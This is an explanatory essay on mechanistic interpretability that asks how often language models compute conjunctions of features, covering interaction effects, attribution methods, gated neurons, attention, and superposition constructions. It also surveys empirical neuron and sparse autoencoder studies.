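# How common conjunctive feature computation is in language models

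## What a conjunction is and how it is measured

A conjunction, or logical AND, is a computation whose result appears only when two or more inputs are present together. For example, a language model, which predicts text one piece at a time, needs both names to continue "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", because most people called Michael or Jordan do not play it. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, studies this case at length. A model that has learned that Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan play basketball should not predict that someone called Michael Duncan does too.

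How often models compute conjunctions matters because researchers mostly explain what happens inside a model by listing the influences on a result and putting a number on each. This works if the influences are additive, meaning that their joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects. It doesn't work for a conjunction, because the effect depends on the influences occurring together. If "Michael" and "Jordan" produce "basketball" only as a pair, the result can't be divided into a part from each word.

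Additive accounts are good approximations, with a few exceptions, if conjunctions are rare or have little effect, but they will give wrong predictions about what the model does after a change if conjunctions are common. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) point out in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* that the combined effect of several parts can't be worked out from their separate effects alone, because later steps in the model can make those effects reinforce or suppress one another.

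### The parts of a model and the ways of testing them

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common names are often single tokens, but many other names span several. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses a test sentence that stops after "Petunia Durs", and the model has to supply "ley".

For every token the model keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. The model's layers work on it in turn, and each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position on its own, through a nonlinear function. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps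 as equations, which in simplified form are:

x_mid = x + attention(x, earlier positions)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Both parts add their output to the vector, so at any depth the stream is the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier parts added. The habit of adding up comes from this, and it is exactly right for the stream itself. But the computation inside each part, before its result is added to the stream, need not be additive.

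A feature is a direction in these vectors, or a single unit, that responds to a recognisable property of the text. Single neurons often make poor features because many respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train auxiliary networks to find better ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a vector as a sum of a few features from a large set. A transcoder approximates an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, using many features of which only a few are active at a time. Each transcoder feature computes a weighted sum of its input, adds a constant (the bias), and applies the ReLU function, max(0, x), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. One transcoder feature that Dunefsky and colleagues examined in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, responds most to "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European, mostly Polish, surnames.

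A circuit is a subset of the model's parts, with the connections between them, that carries out one behaviour. For example, GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The circuit for this behaviour can be tiny. Conmy and colleagues' search procedure kept 68 of 32,000 connections for sentences like this one.

Researchers find out which parts belong to a circuit by changing their activations. Ablation replaces a part's activation with zero, or with its average over many texts. A more targeted method replaces it with the same part's activation on another version of the prompt. One form of this, noising, runs the model on the normal prompt and inserts an activation from an altered prompt to see what breaks. The other, denoising, does the reverse, inserting a normal activation into the altered run to see what recovers.

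Noising and denoising can disagree. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination. Noising any one of the head, the token "Peace" or the neuron breaks the completion. Denoising the head alone recovers nothing because "Peace" is still missing, and denoising "Peace" alone fails because "Nobel" is still missing. Only denoising the neuron restores the answer by itself, because the neuron comes after the two words are combined.

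An attribution graph is a diagram of such influences for one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version whose nodes are tokens, transcoder features and possible next tokens, plus error terms for whatever the transcoder misses. The value of each edge is the earlier node's activation times a weight. A feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges, and the feature becomes active if that sum passes a threshold. The sums are exact because the method fixes attention patterns and some other nonlinear steps at their values on that prompt. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) do the same.

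### The interaction effect

Take any quantity f inside the model that depends on two inputs, and write 1 where an input is present and 0 where it is absent. The interaction effect is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

This quantity is the part of the joint effect that the two separate effects do not account for. For "Michael Jordan", the four cases are the full name, Michael with another surname, Jordan with another first name, and a name with neither. Google DeepMind's team computed this quantity for single neurons, averaging over the names in each group, and called it the non-linear excess. The same idea applies to two known athletes. If f is additive, then f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) must equal f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan), because both sides add up the same contributions from Michael, Jordan, Tim and Duncan.

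Three units with inputs a and b, each either 0 or 1, cover the basic cases.

| | AND: ReLU(a + b − 1) | OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) | Sum: a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with neither input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with one input | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with both inputs | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Interaction effect | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Loss on removing one input of two | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gain on restoring one input alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
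| Gradient times activation, per input, with both present | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The AND unit, ReLU(a + b − 1), outputs 1 when both inputs are present. Noising removes one input at a time, and removing either lowers the output to 0. The whole output therefore seems to depend on each input, and the two losses add up to 2 even though the output never exceeds 1. Denoising starts with both inputs absent and restores one at a time. Restoring either input alone leaves the output at 0, so neither seems to contribute anything.

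Gradient times activation is a common shortcut that credits each input with its value times the slope of the output with respect to it. When both inputs are present, the AND unit is above its threshold and both slopes are 1, so each input receives a credit of 1 × 1 = 1. The credits again sum to 2 although the output is 1, because they leave out the bias of −1 inside the ReLU, which is not an input. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe the same fault in a unit with a bias of −10 and an input just above 10. The shortcut credits the input with slightly more than 10 and the bias with −10, although the output is close to zero. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that any attribution method meeting a few basic axioms matches gradient times input on linear functions and differs from it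 by a remainder on other functions.

The OR unit has the opposite problem. When both inputs are present, removing either one doesn't change the output and both slopes are zero, so each input gets a credit of 0 even though together they fully determine the output. Shrikumar and colleagues open their paper with a network of this kind.

The more awkward comparison is between the AND unit and the sum. Removing an input costs 1 in both, and gradient times activation gives each input 1 in both. Someone who only removes single inputs from a working model, or only takes gradients there, and never checks the scores against the total, cannot tell a conjunction from an addition. The gain from restoring one input alone does separate them. Rearranging the formula shows why:

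interaction effect = [f(1,1) − f(0,1)] − [f(1,0) − f(0,0)]

The first bracket is the loss from removing a while b is present, and the second is the gain from adding a while b is absent. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this contrast to classify the connections in a circuit in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. Connections that only a noising search finds count as AND, those that only a denoising search finds count as OR, and those that both searches find count as "ADDER", their term for a sum.

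Shapley values divide the credit more fairly but do not remove the ambiguity. They average the effect of adding an input over all the orders in which the inputs can arrive. Each input of the AND unit gets 1/2, because it adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, and the two halves sum to the output. Each input of the OR unit also gets 1/2, because it adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) illustrates the general problem with a model of bicycle rentals. If the model's sensitivity to wind depends on the temperature, the separate scores for wind and temperature still sum correctly but do not reveal that dependence. A second round of attribution, to pairs of features, does reveal it. For every additive model, the terms for pairs of different features are zero.

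In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) tested how much this ambiguity matters in practice. He gave models that classify medical notes an artificial rule, for instance that a note counts as an emergency if two code words both occur. Other language models, which saw a score for each word but not the rule, then had to predict the classifier's decisions. On ten notes that contained only part of the required pair, Gemma4-31B predicted none correctly from the scores alone and all ten once the explanation included the sign of the pair's interaction. Of the other three predicting models, one improved about as much and two hardly improved. Ten notes is a small sample. Once the two words are known, the formula needs only four runs of the classifier, which gave the right sign in 98 to 100 percent of cases.

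Few real units compute a pure sum or a pure AND. For example, a unit might compute ReLU(a + b − t), with t between 0 and 1. Its output is 1 − t with one input alone and 2 − t with both, so the interaction effect is t. The unit is a sum at t = 0, an AND at t = 1, and a mixture of the two in between. A positive interaction effect therefore shows that the inputs' combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects, but not whether either input has an effect alone.

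The interaction effect between two inputs can also depend on a third. The unit ReLU(a + b + c − 2) is active only when all three inputs are present, so the interaction effect between a and b is 0 when c is absent. A test on two words can therefore miss a three-word conjunction because the third word is not in the prompt.

### Four meanings of "common"

The most literal measure is the share of units, or of connections between them, that are conjunctive. Because interaction comes in degrees, this count needs a cut-off. It also needs a method for finding the units, and the result depends considerably on which method is used. Chen and colleagues got different mixes of AND, OR and ADDER connections from different search methods. A greedy search, which tests connections one after another and keeps those above a threshold, found nearly equal numbers of the three types. Methods that learn a mask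 over all the connections at once found far more ADDERs than either of the other types. The rule that sorts connections into these types also misclassifies some plain sums as ANDs when the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search.

Another approach measures how much of an output's variation comes from interactions. Ma and colleagues switch features off in random combinations, fit the best additive formula to the model's responses, and calculate the fraction of the variance that the formula doesn't explain. For the AND unit, with each input present half the time, that fraction is only one third, even though the unit computes nothing but a conjunction. The outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1 have a variance of 3/16. The best additive formula is a/2 + b/2 − 1/4, which is off by 1/4 in every case, so its mean squared error is 1/16.

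The fraction also depends on how often the inputs occur. If each input is present independently with probability p, the fraction is (1 − p)/(1 + p), which is 5 percent when p is 0.9 and 82 percent when p is 0.1. Particular first names and surnames are rare in ordinary text, so an experiment in which each feature is on half the time can make a name-like conjunction look more additive than it would across natural prompts. We therefore can't infer from a low fraction how many units are conjunctive.

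How much of the variation an additive formula captures does not determine how well it preserves the model's predictions, because some of the variation can matter much more or less than its size suggests. The additive formula for the AND unit gives 3/4 when both inputs are present, 1/4 when one is, and −1/4 when neither is. If later layers depend only on which case scores highest, the formula works as well as the real unit. If they depend on the output being zero for every Michael who is not Jordan, the formula's 1/4 could make the predictions much worse. To find out which is true, a researcher has to replace the unit with an additive substitute and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token.

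Finally, one can count the behaviours that contain at least one conjunction, however small its part. Nearly all behaviours could meet this criterion even if the other measures came out low. For example, the attribution graph that Ameisen and colleagues drew for the Michael Jordan prompt has an early feature that responds to the token pair "Michael Jordan", so the behaviour includes a conjunction. After that, one path runs from the name to features about basketball, another runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and their contributions add up in the score for "basketball".

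The same graph shows that whether a computation counts as a conjunction depends on the choice of inputs. Recognising Michael Jordan is a conjunction of tokens, but it may not be a conjunction of features, because a feature for the whole name already contains the AND. Later computation can use that one feature alone, so the influences on "basketball" can be perfectly additive. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring observation that the first stages of processing turn the surface tokens of a name into a representation of its meaning. An analysis that begins after those stages will find fewer conjunctions than one that begins with the tokens.

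Ma and colleagues measured how much the choice of features alone can change the result. They compared SAE features with rotated versions of them, which are other directions that span the same part of the activation and have the same total. In Mistral-7B, on sentences where a verb has to agree with its subject, the additive formula typically left 2 percent of the variance unexplained with the SAE features and 12 percent with the rotated ones. The SAE features were more additive in all 18 combinations of model and task. The result also depends on the scale on which the output is measured. Contributions that add exactly in logits, the raw scores behind a model's probabilities, do not add in the probabilities. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the same increase of 2 in a logit raises the probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting value.

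## How transformers can compute conjunctions

Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, can compute a conjunction in three ways. A neuron in an MLP layer can stay at zero until the sum of its inputs passes a threshold that two features reach only together. A gated neuron, which most recent models use instead, multiplies two values it reads from the residual stream. Attention multiplies a feature at one position by a feature at another, and the product sets how much information moves between them. Every layer contains attention and one of the two kinds of neuron, so every layer can compute conjunctions.

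### Neurons with a threshold

The AND unit ReLU(a + b − 1) extends to any number of inputs. Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, prove a short lemma about it. If the inputs x₁ to x_m are each 0 or 1, then

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_m − (m − 1))

equals 1 when all m inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The sum can only reach m if every input is 1, and subtracting m − 1 then leaves 1. In every other case the sum is at most m − 1, so the result is zero or negative and ReLU returns 0.

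They use the lemma to show that a transformer can reproduce any n-gram model exactly. An n-gram model predicts the next token by looking up the previous n − 1 tokens, called the history, in a table of probabilities. In their first construction, each of n − 1 attention heads copies the token a different fixed number of places back. The MLP has one neuron for every possible history, and each neuron computes an AND over the n − 1 copied tokens, so only the neuron for the current history is active. That neuron selects the matching row of the table.

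This is a very inefficient way to predict text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it needs 2.5 billion neurons to cover every history of just two tokens. Svete and Cotterell don't suggest that real models work like this, and they give two other constructions for the same n-gram model, so the proof only shows that a transformer could work this way. Trained models do contain neurons that respond to particular short sequences of tokens, but the evidence for that comes from observing the models, not from the proof.

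### Gated neurons

A gated neuron has two sets of input weights. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write the version found in the Llama and OLMo models as

activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where x is the residual stream vector after normalisation. Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU that stays close to its input for large positive values and close to zero for large negative ones. If the gate weights read feature a and the linear input weights read feature b, the product is large only when both are present. No threshold is necessary.

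Usually both sets of weights will read a little of each feature. Suppose the gate's reading is g₀ + g_a·a + g_b·b, the linear input's reading is i₀ + i_a·a + i_b·b, and the gate is open far enough that Swish hardly changes its input. Multiplying the two gives an interaction effect of

g_a·i_b + g_b·i_a

The constants g₀ and i₀ disappear from the interaction effect, but they remain in the separate effects of a and b. A neuron whose gate is open on nearly all text (a large g₀) therefore behaves much like a linear unit with a small conjunction added. How conjunctive a gated neuron is in practice depends on how much its gate varies from one text to another, which the weights alone don't show. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) makes a related point: the slope of a gated neuron's response to its input depends on the gate's value, and can be negative on average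 if the gate is usually closed.

A gate is only roughly an AND, because a closed gate can let a little through with the sign reversed. This happens because Swish dips to about −0.28 for negative inputs before it returns to zero. Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron in OLMo-7B where this seems to matter. The neuron normally pushes the prediction away from the word "again". After a word like "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, its gate is slightly negative and the neuron pushes towards "again" instead. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) examines ten gated models and traces part of the damping in their MLP layers (the tendency to shrink a change in the input) to neurons with closed gates.

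Gerstner and Schütze also computed the cosine similarity between the gate weights and the linear input weights of every gated neuron in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. This similarity is 1 or −1 if the two weight vectors lie along the same line and 0 if they are orthogonal. It was close to 0 for the vast majority of neurons. They conclude that most neurons use two directions in the residual stream, which allows more complex behaviour than one direction would.

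This is weaker evidence for conjunctions than it may seem, because random vectors with thousands of entries are almost always nearly orthogonal. With 3,000 entries, the cosine is typically around 0.02. Weights start out random, so the two vectors would be nearly orthogonal if training had done nothing to align them. The measurement does rule out that training usually pulls the two together until the neuron reads a single direction.

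In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of the neurons have output weights that point in a similar direction to one of their sets of input weights, and the share reaches half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80 percent of these neurons perform what Gerstner and Schütze call conditional enrichment, where the output resembles the linear input and the gate reads something else. In their example, the linear input and the output both represent the word "review", and the gate represents the expectation of a verb. The neuron computes a conjunction of these two recognisable features, because it strengthens "review" only where a verb is likely to come next.

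However, many of these neurons may be doing something simpler, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. Two orthogonal vectors can both be similar to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). If (1, 1) is the direction for one concept, a neuron with gate weights (1, 0) and input weights (0, 1) tests for that concept twice, which makes the test stricter. A neuron with (1, 0) in both places is active on half of the plane, whereas the double-checking neuron activates positively (setting aside the small leak) only in the quarter where both coordinates are positive. One neuron in OLMo-7B raises the probability of "well" when both of its readings indicate that "well" is already a likely next word, and its strongest activation in Gerstner and Schütze's sample is on "Oh".

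A double-checking neuron computes a conjunction of two directions, but not of two features that a person would list separately. If most gated neurons are double-checking neurons, the number of neurons with orthogonal weights greatly overstates the number of conjunctions between distinct features. This study doesn't show how many are. Three of its six detailed case studies show double checking, but Gerstner and Schütze chose neurons from the last few layers that they expected to be interpretable, and they acknowledge that this could be called cherry-picking.

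A gate can also respond to several unrelated things. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits the gate weights of one neuron in Gemma-2-2B into components, including ones for words about time, negation, and graphical interface programming. To test four of these components, the paper used a language model to write 40 sentences meant to activate the neuron through each one and 40 neutral sentences. The neuron's peak activation was higher on the matching sentences than on the neutral ones. A neuron like this is closer to "(A or B or C) and D" than to "A and D".

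### Attention

An attention head computes a score for each pair of positions. It turns the vector at the current position t into a query and the vector at an earlier position s into a key, and the score is their dot product:

score = (W_Q x_t) · (W_K x_s)

If x_t is a sum of features f_i with strengths a_i, and x_s is a sum of features f_j with strengths b_j, this expands to

score = Σ a_i b_j (W_Q f_i) · (W_K f_j)

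Each term in the attention score is the product of one feature at the current position and one at the earlier position, so it is zero if either feature is missing. The interaction effect between the two features is (W_Q f_i) · (W_K f_j). The heads in Svete and Cotterell's construction use this to find tokens by position. The query encodes the current position t, and the key encodes s + h, where s is the earlier position and h is a fixed distance. The score is highest when t = s + h, so the head finds the token exactly h places back.

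Two features at the same position only add up in the score, but they can still interact in their effect on the attention weight, because the softmax then exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials over all positions. For example, suppose one token has a score of 5, and two features each add 4 to the score of another token, which is otherwise 0. The second token gets less than 1 percent of the attention with neither feature present, 27 percent with one, and 95 percent with both. The interaction effect on the attention weight is 0.42, although the effects on the score are additive.

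The head then multiplies the attention weight by information from the earlier position and adds the result to the residual stream. A method that holds attention weights fixed, such as the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, will therefore miss any conjunction formed this way. Queries and keys usually have only 64 or 128 entries, so a head that tests for many more unrelated pairs of features than that will confuse some of them.

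### More conjunctions than neurons

Svete and Cotterell's lemma uses one neuron per conjunction. If models had to work that way, they could compute no more conjunctions than they have neurons. That limit would be fairly low, since 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, far more than the number of neurons in a typical layer.

Dmitry Vaintrob, Jake Mendel and Kaarel Hänni found a much more efficient method, which *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) presents with proofs. It takes m inputs, each 0 or 1, and makes the AND of every pair available at once. The method depends on sparsity, meaning that at most s of the inputs are 1 at the same time, where s is small.

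Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the inputs: each input has a weight of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The neuron also has a bias of −1, so its output is the number of active inputs in its subset minus one, or zero if none are active. It is therefore active when at least two of those inputs are on, but you can't tell which ones from its output alone.

To compute the AND of two inputs, we average the outputs of all the neurons that read both. If both inputs are on, each of these neurons outputs at least 1, so the average is at least 1. If only one is on, a neuron outputs 0 unless it also reads another active input. If neither is on, it outputs 0 unless it reads at least two other active inputs. These exceptions are uncommon when p and s are small, and averaging over many neurons keeps them from adding up to a false signal.

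For example, with 1,000 inputs (four of them on), 10,000 neurons, and p = 0.1, about 100 neurons read any given pair of inputs. Their expected average output is as follows.

| State of the pair | Other inputs that are on | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | 2 | 1.2 |
| One on | 3 | 0.3 |
| Neither on | 4 | 0.06 |

A cut-off between 0.3 and 1 separates the true ANDs from the rest, with about one neuron for every 50 pairs.

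In the general proof, p is log²m/√d for a layer of d neurons, which gives each pair about log⁴m neurons. When s is fixed, the error in the average is at most on the order of log⁴m/√d, so keeping it below ε requires on the order of log⁸m/ε² neurons. This eventually grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but for 1,000 inputs, log⁸m is about 5 million, ten times the number of pairs. Hänni and colleagues chose the exponents to make the proof work for very large m, and the example above shows that smaller layers can do well.

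In this version, each input has its own entry in the vector, but in a real model, features share the residual stream in superposition. Hänni and colleagues extend the method to this case. If the feature directions are nearly orthogonal, a dot product with each direction approximately recovers the feature's value, and a neuron's input weights can include this step. The errors in the recovered values raise the required width to about √m, ignoring logarithmic factors. Errors would also build up from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that correct them. Networks of width about m^(2/3) can then carry out long sequences of logical operations on m features. A bias of −(k − 1) instead of −1 gives ANDs of k inputs.

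*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a limit on such savings. A network that computes a chosen list of m′ ANDs, with both inputs and outputs in superposition, needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ parameters. This is because each list of ANDs requires a different setting of the weights, and the number of bits needed to tell the settings apart is the logarithm of the number of lists. The paper also gives a construction with about √m′ · log m′ neurons, which is close to the minimum.

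The bound on parameters also holds for the construction by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, even though its number of neurons grows only with a power of log m. Adler and Shavit explain that it can use so few neurons because its inputs and outputs aren't in superposition. Reading off the outputs takes a separate set of weights for every pair. *Compressed Computation* (2025) writes this read-off as a second matrix and points out that the model therefore effectively has two layers.

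A layer of n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n ANDs in superposition. This is far more than one per neuron, but far fewer than the exponentially many features that n neurons can store. Capacity is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so limited capacity is not a reason to expect conjunctions to be rare in large models.

These constructions depend on sparsity, meaning that few features are on at the same time. The network size that Adler and Shavit's construction requires grows exponentially with the number of inputs that are on together, and Hänni and colleagues say it is an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real models are sparse.

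*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) tested whether ordinary training produces anything similar. It trained small networks, with 16 hidden neurons and one output, on Boolean formulas that pair 16 inputs into eight ANDs, such as "(x₃ and x₁₁) or (x₉ and x₁₃) or …". In the neurons that raise the output, the two inputs of each AND had nearly identical patterns of positive and negative weights. For example, x₃ and x₁₁ both had positive weights on the same six neurons. These neurons also had clearly negative biases, so they compute a soft AND of the form ReLU(x_i + x_j − b), where b need not be 1.

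The neurons that lower the output instead gave the two inputs of an AND weights of opposite sign, so they were active when one input was present without the other. To recover the formula from the weights alone, Adler and colleagues took the absolute values of the first layer's weights and matched each input with the input whose weights correlated most closely with its own. With enough training data, this almost always reproduced the whole formula.

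The network had 16 neurons for eight ANDs, enough for each AND to have its own, but it computed them with overlapping sets of neurons. Adler and colleagues suspect that training finds overlapping solutions because there are many more of them. If language models do the same, inspecting neurons one at a time would miss many conjunctions.

However, the trained networks fell far short of the theoretical capacity. With ANDs of four inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons, errors began to appear once the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons. For 64 neurons, the theoretical bound, n²/log n, is nearly 1,000. The comparison is loose because the bound omits a constant factor and concerns ANDs of two inputs, but it suggests that training may find much less efficient solutions than the proofs show are possible. The formulas also consisted entirely of ANDs, so the experiment shows how networks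 compute ANDs when they have to, without measuring how often language requires them.

### Readable but unused conjunctions

Probes, the usual tool for finding information in a model's activations, don't work well for counting conjunctions. A probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on the activations. If a model represents a and b along separate directions, a probe can compute a/2 + b/2 − 1/4, the best additive formula for a AND b. With a cut-off at 1/2, the probe is right every time, even if no part of the model has computed the AND.

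Hänni and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition, which requires the read-off to be within a small error ε of the correct value, 0 or 1. Any linear formula in a and b is off by at least 1/4 in at least one of the four cases, because an AND has an interaction effect of 1 and a linear formula has none, so the sizes of the four errors must add up to at least 1. If the error is below 1/4 in all four cases, the read-off must depend nonlinearly on a and b.

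XOR (exclusive or) is a clearer test because it is 1 when exactly one of two features, a and b, is present, and no linear cut-off on a and b can separate its cases. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had suggested that a model which linearly represents two features also tends to represent their XOR, even when the model has no apparent use for it. Sam Marks tested this claim in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024). He thought it very implausible and ran experiments to refute it, but his probes detected the XORs.

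If models had dedicated computations for all these XORs, they would have trouble fitting them in. Marks points out that the number of XORs grows exponentially once they can involve more than two features, and 100 features give about 10³⁰. The XORs could instead be a side effect of other computations, and a reply to Marks's post describes how. If some neurons help compute both A and B, they will be closer to saturation when B is active, so the representation of A will differ slightly depending on B. A probe can pick up that difference. The reply adds that models may have this interference because it allows more computation to fit into the same layers.

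Marks was not fully satisfied, since it remained unclear why a model would compute any nonlinear function of two arbitrary features. Hänni and colleagues later gave a possible answer by proving that a wide enough untrained layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of its inputs readable within a small error, provided that the inputs are sparse.

The read-off for a pair of features a and b adds the outputs of the neurons whose weights for a and b have the same sign, and subtracts the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs. Suppose the weights come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If only a is on, the average output is about 0.40 in both groups, so the difference is zero. If both are on, the average is 0.80 in the same-sign group but 0.33 in the opposite-sign group, where the two weights partly cancel. Scaling this difference of 0.47 up to 1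 gives the AND. XOR can then be computed linearly as a + b − 2·AND(a, b).

Hänni and colleagues present this theorem as evidence that real networks may well use their construction, since even random weights come close to it. They point out that it also means probes would find every possible pairwise AND in an untrained layer whose output is never used, and suggest this as an explanation for what Marks found. They add that even a direction that explains 80 percent of the variance may not be strong evidence that the model uses the concept, and that some of the features found by sparse autoencoders may play no part in the model's computation.

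## Neurons and features that respond to combinations of inputs

To find out whether trained models compute conjunctions, researchers often look at what activates a single neuron or feature. They run the model on a large body of text, record how active the unit is at each token, and read the passages where it is most active. If all these passages contain "social security", the unit seems to detect that phrase.

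However, a unit that only adds its inputs would produce the same passages as a true AND. The sum is higher for the phrase than for either word alone, so if the corpus contains the phrase at least 20 times, the 20 strongest activations will all be on "social security". A unit that responds only to the second word can also produce them, if that word rarely appears in the corpus without the first. Establishing a conjunction therefore also requires checking that the unit is inactive, or nearly so, when only one of the inputs is present.

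### Compound words and other short sequences

In 2022, researchers reported neurons in early layers that respond to the last piece of a word split into several tokens, such as the "ing" of "Trend|ing". They described this as de-tokenization, in which the model combines arbitrary word pieces into a representation of the whole word or phrase. But they judged neurons mainly by their strongest activations, and didn't systematically check whether the same neurons also activated on "ing" after other word pieces.

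In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested 21 compound terms in seven Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They chose terms such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose words mean something quite different apart. For each term, they looked for neurons that respond to the two words together, but not to the first word followed by a different word or the second word preceded by a different word. They found many individual neurons that made this distinction almost perfectly. In their explanation, an attention head brings "social" to the position of "security", where the neuron works like an AND unit.

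On a wider range of text, though, the same neurons responded to many unrelated sequences. One neuron in the smallest model is active on "factors" after "prime" but also on "Coven" after "International", so its activity alone isn't enough to identify the phrase.

Several such neurons together can identify a phrase. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons from the same layer that respond to "social security" but mostly not to either word alone. Each is sometimes more active on other phrases, but those phrases differ from neuron to neuron. The sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. This resembles the construction by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, where averaging over many shared neurons recovers a single AND. The construction suits short sequences especially well because only one sequence of a given length can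 end at each token, so two sequences of the same length never interfere at the same position.

Gurnee and colleagues believe that this is one of the main functions of early layers. They argue that GPT-3 has probably learned about more people than it has neurons (about 5 million), and that it needs a nonlinear step to recognise names that span several tokens. They also found that neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers combine large input weights with strongly negative biases, as expected of neurons with a high threshold. But a neuron that picks out a single token from many overlapping features also needs a high threshold, so we can't tell from the weights how many of these neurons are conjunctive.

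Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, counted neurons across whole models instead of searching for particular phrases. They studied Meta's OPT models, which have up to 66 billion parameters, on more than 5 million tokens of text. These models use ReLU, so an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero. A neuron counts as a token detector if one to five tokens account for at least 95 percent of its activations and each of those tokens activates it at least 95 percent of the times it appears.

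The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2 percent of its 2.4 million neurons. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. They respond regardless of the preceding text, so they are clear examples of non-conjunctive units, although some earlier step may have to combine the pieces of a word.

Voita and colleagues also looked for detectors of three-token sequences, with the same percentages but up to 50 sequences per neuron. Larger models have more of these neurons, and the number of sequences they cover jumps at 30 billion parameters. It would be tempting to read this as a count of conjunctions, but the criterion can fail in both directions:

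- Suppose a rare token follows only 30 different pairs of tokens in the corpus. A neuron that responds to this token alone has 30 sequences to its name, and counts as a detector of three-token sequences.
- A neuron that responds only to "social security" probably doesn't count, because the phrase can follow far more than 50 different words, and each makes a new three-token sequence. The neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found would also drop out, because they respond to so many unrelated phrases.

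In some layers of the largest OPT model, more than 70 percent of the neurons never activated across more than 20 million tokens of text. These neurons could be useless, or they could respond to patterns too rare to appear in that much text. Specific combinations of words are an obvious candidate.

### One word in one kind of text

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. Many of the resulting features respond to one token in one kind of text, such as "the" in mathematical prose or "<" in HTML. If this description is exact, each of these token-in-context features is a conjunction of a token and a topic. The feature for "the" in mathematical prose, for example, should not activate on "the" in a novel or on most other words in a proof. One of their autoencoders has over a hundred features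 that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context.

The topic half of such a feature depends on many words but need not be a conjunction of them. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) approximates the combined output of several first-layer attention heads in GPT-2 small with a linear summary of the surrounding text. The method needed only the model's weights and one sample text to find hundreds of first-layer neurons that respond to the kind of text in the input. Each word contributes separately to a linear summary, so many weak clues can together indicate the topic without any particular word being necessary.

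Some units that seem to respond to a token in a particular context respond to the context alone. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that is active on the keyword "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. The neuron is active on Go code in general, so the language alone explains this pattern, without a conjunction of "return" and Go.

The number of token-in-context features depends heavily on how many features the autoencoder has. For example, a small autoencoder learns a single feature for all instances of the token " P", while a larger one learns several features for " P" in different contexts. The feature for "the" in mathematics similarly splits into more specific ones, including a machine learning feature that promotes "dataset" and "classifier" and an abstract algebra feature that promotes "quotient" and "subgroup".

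Ameisen and colleagues saw something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model from Anthropic. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features also became less general as the researchers made the transcoder larger, so a count of conjunctive features depends partly on the transcoder size they choose.

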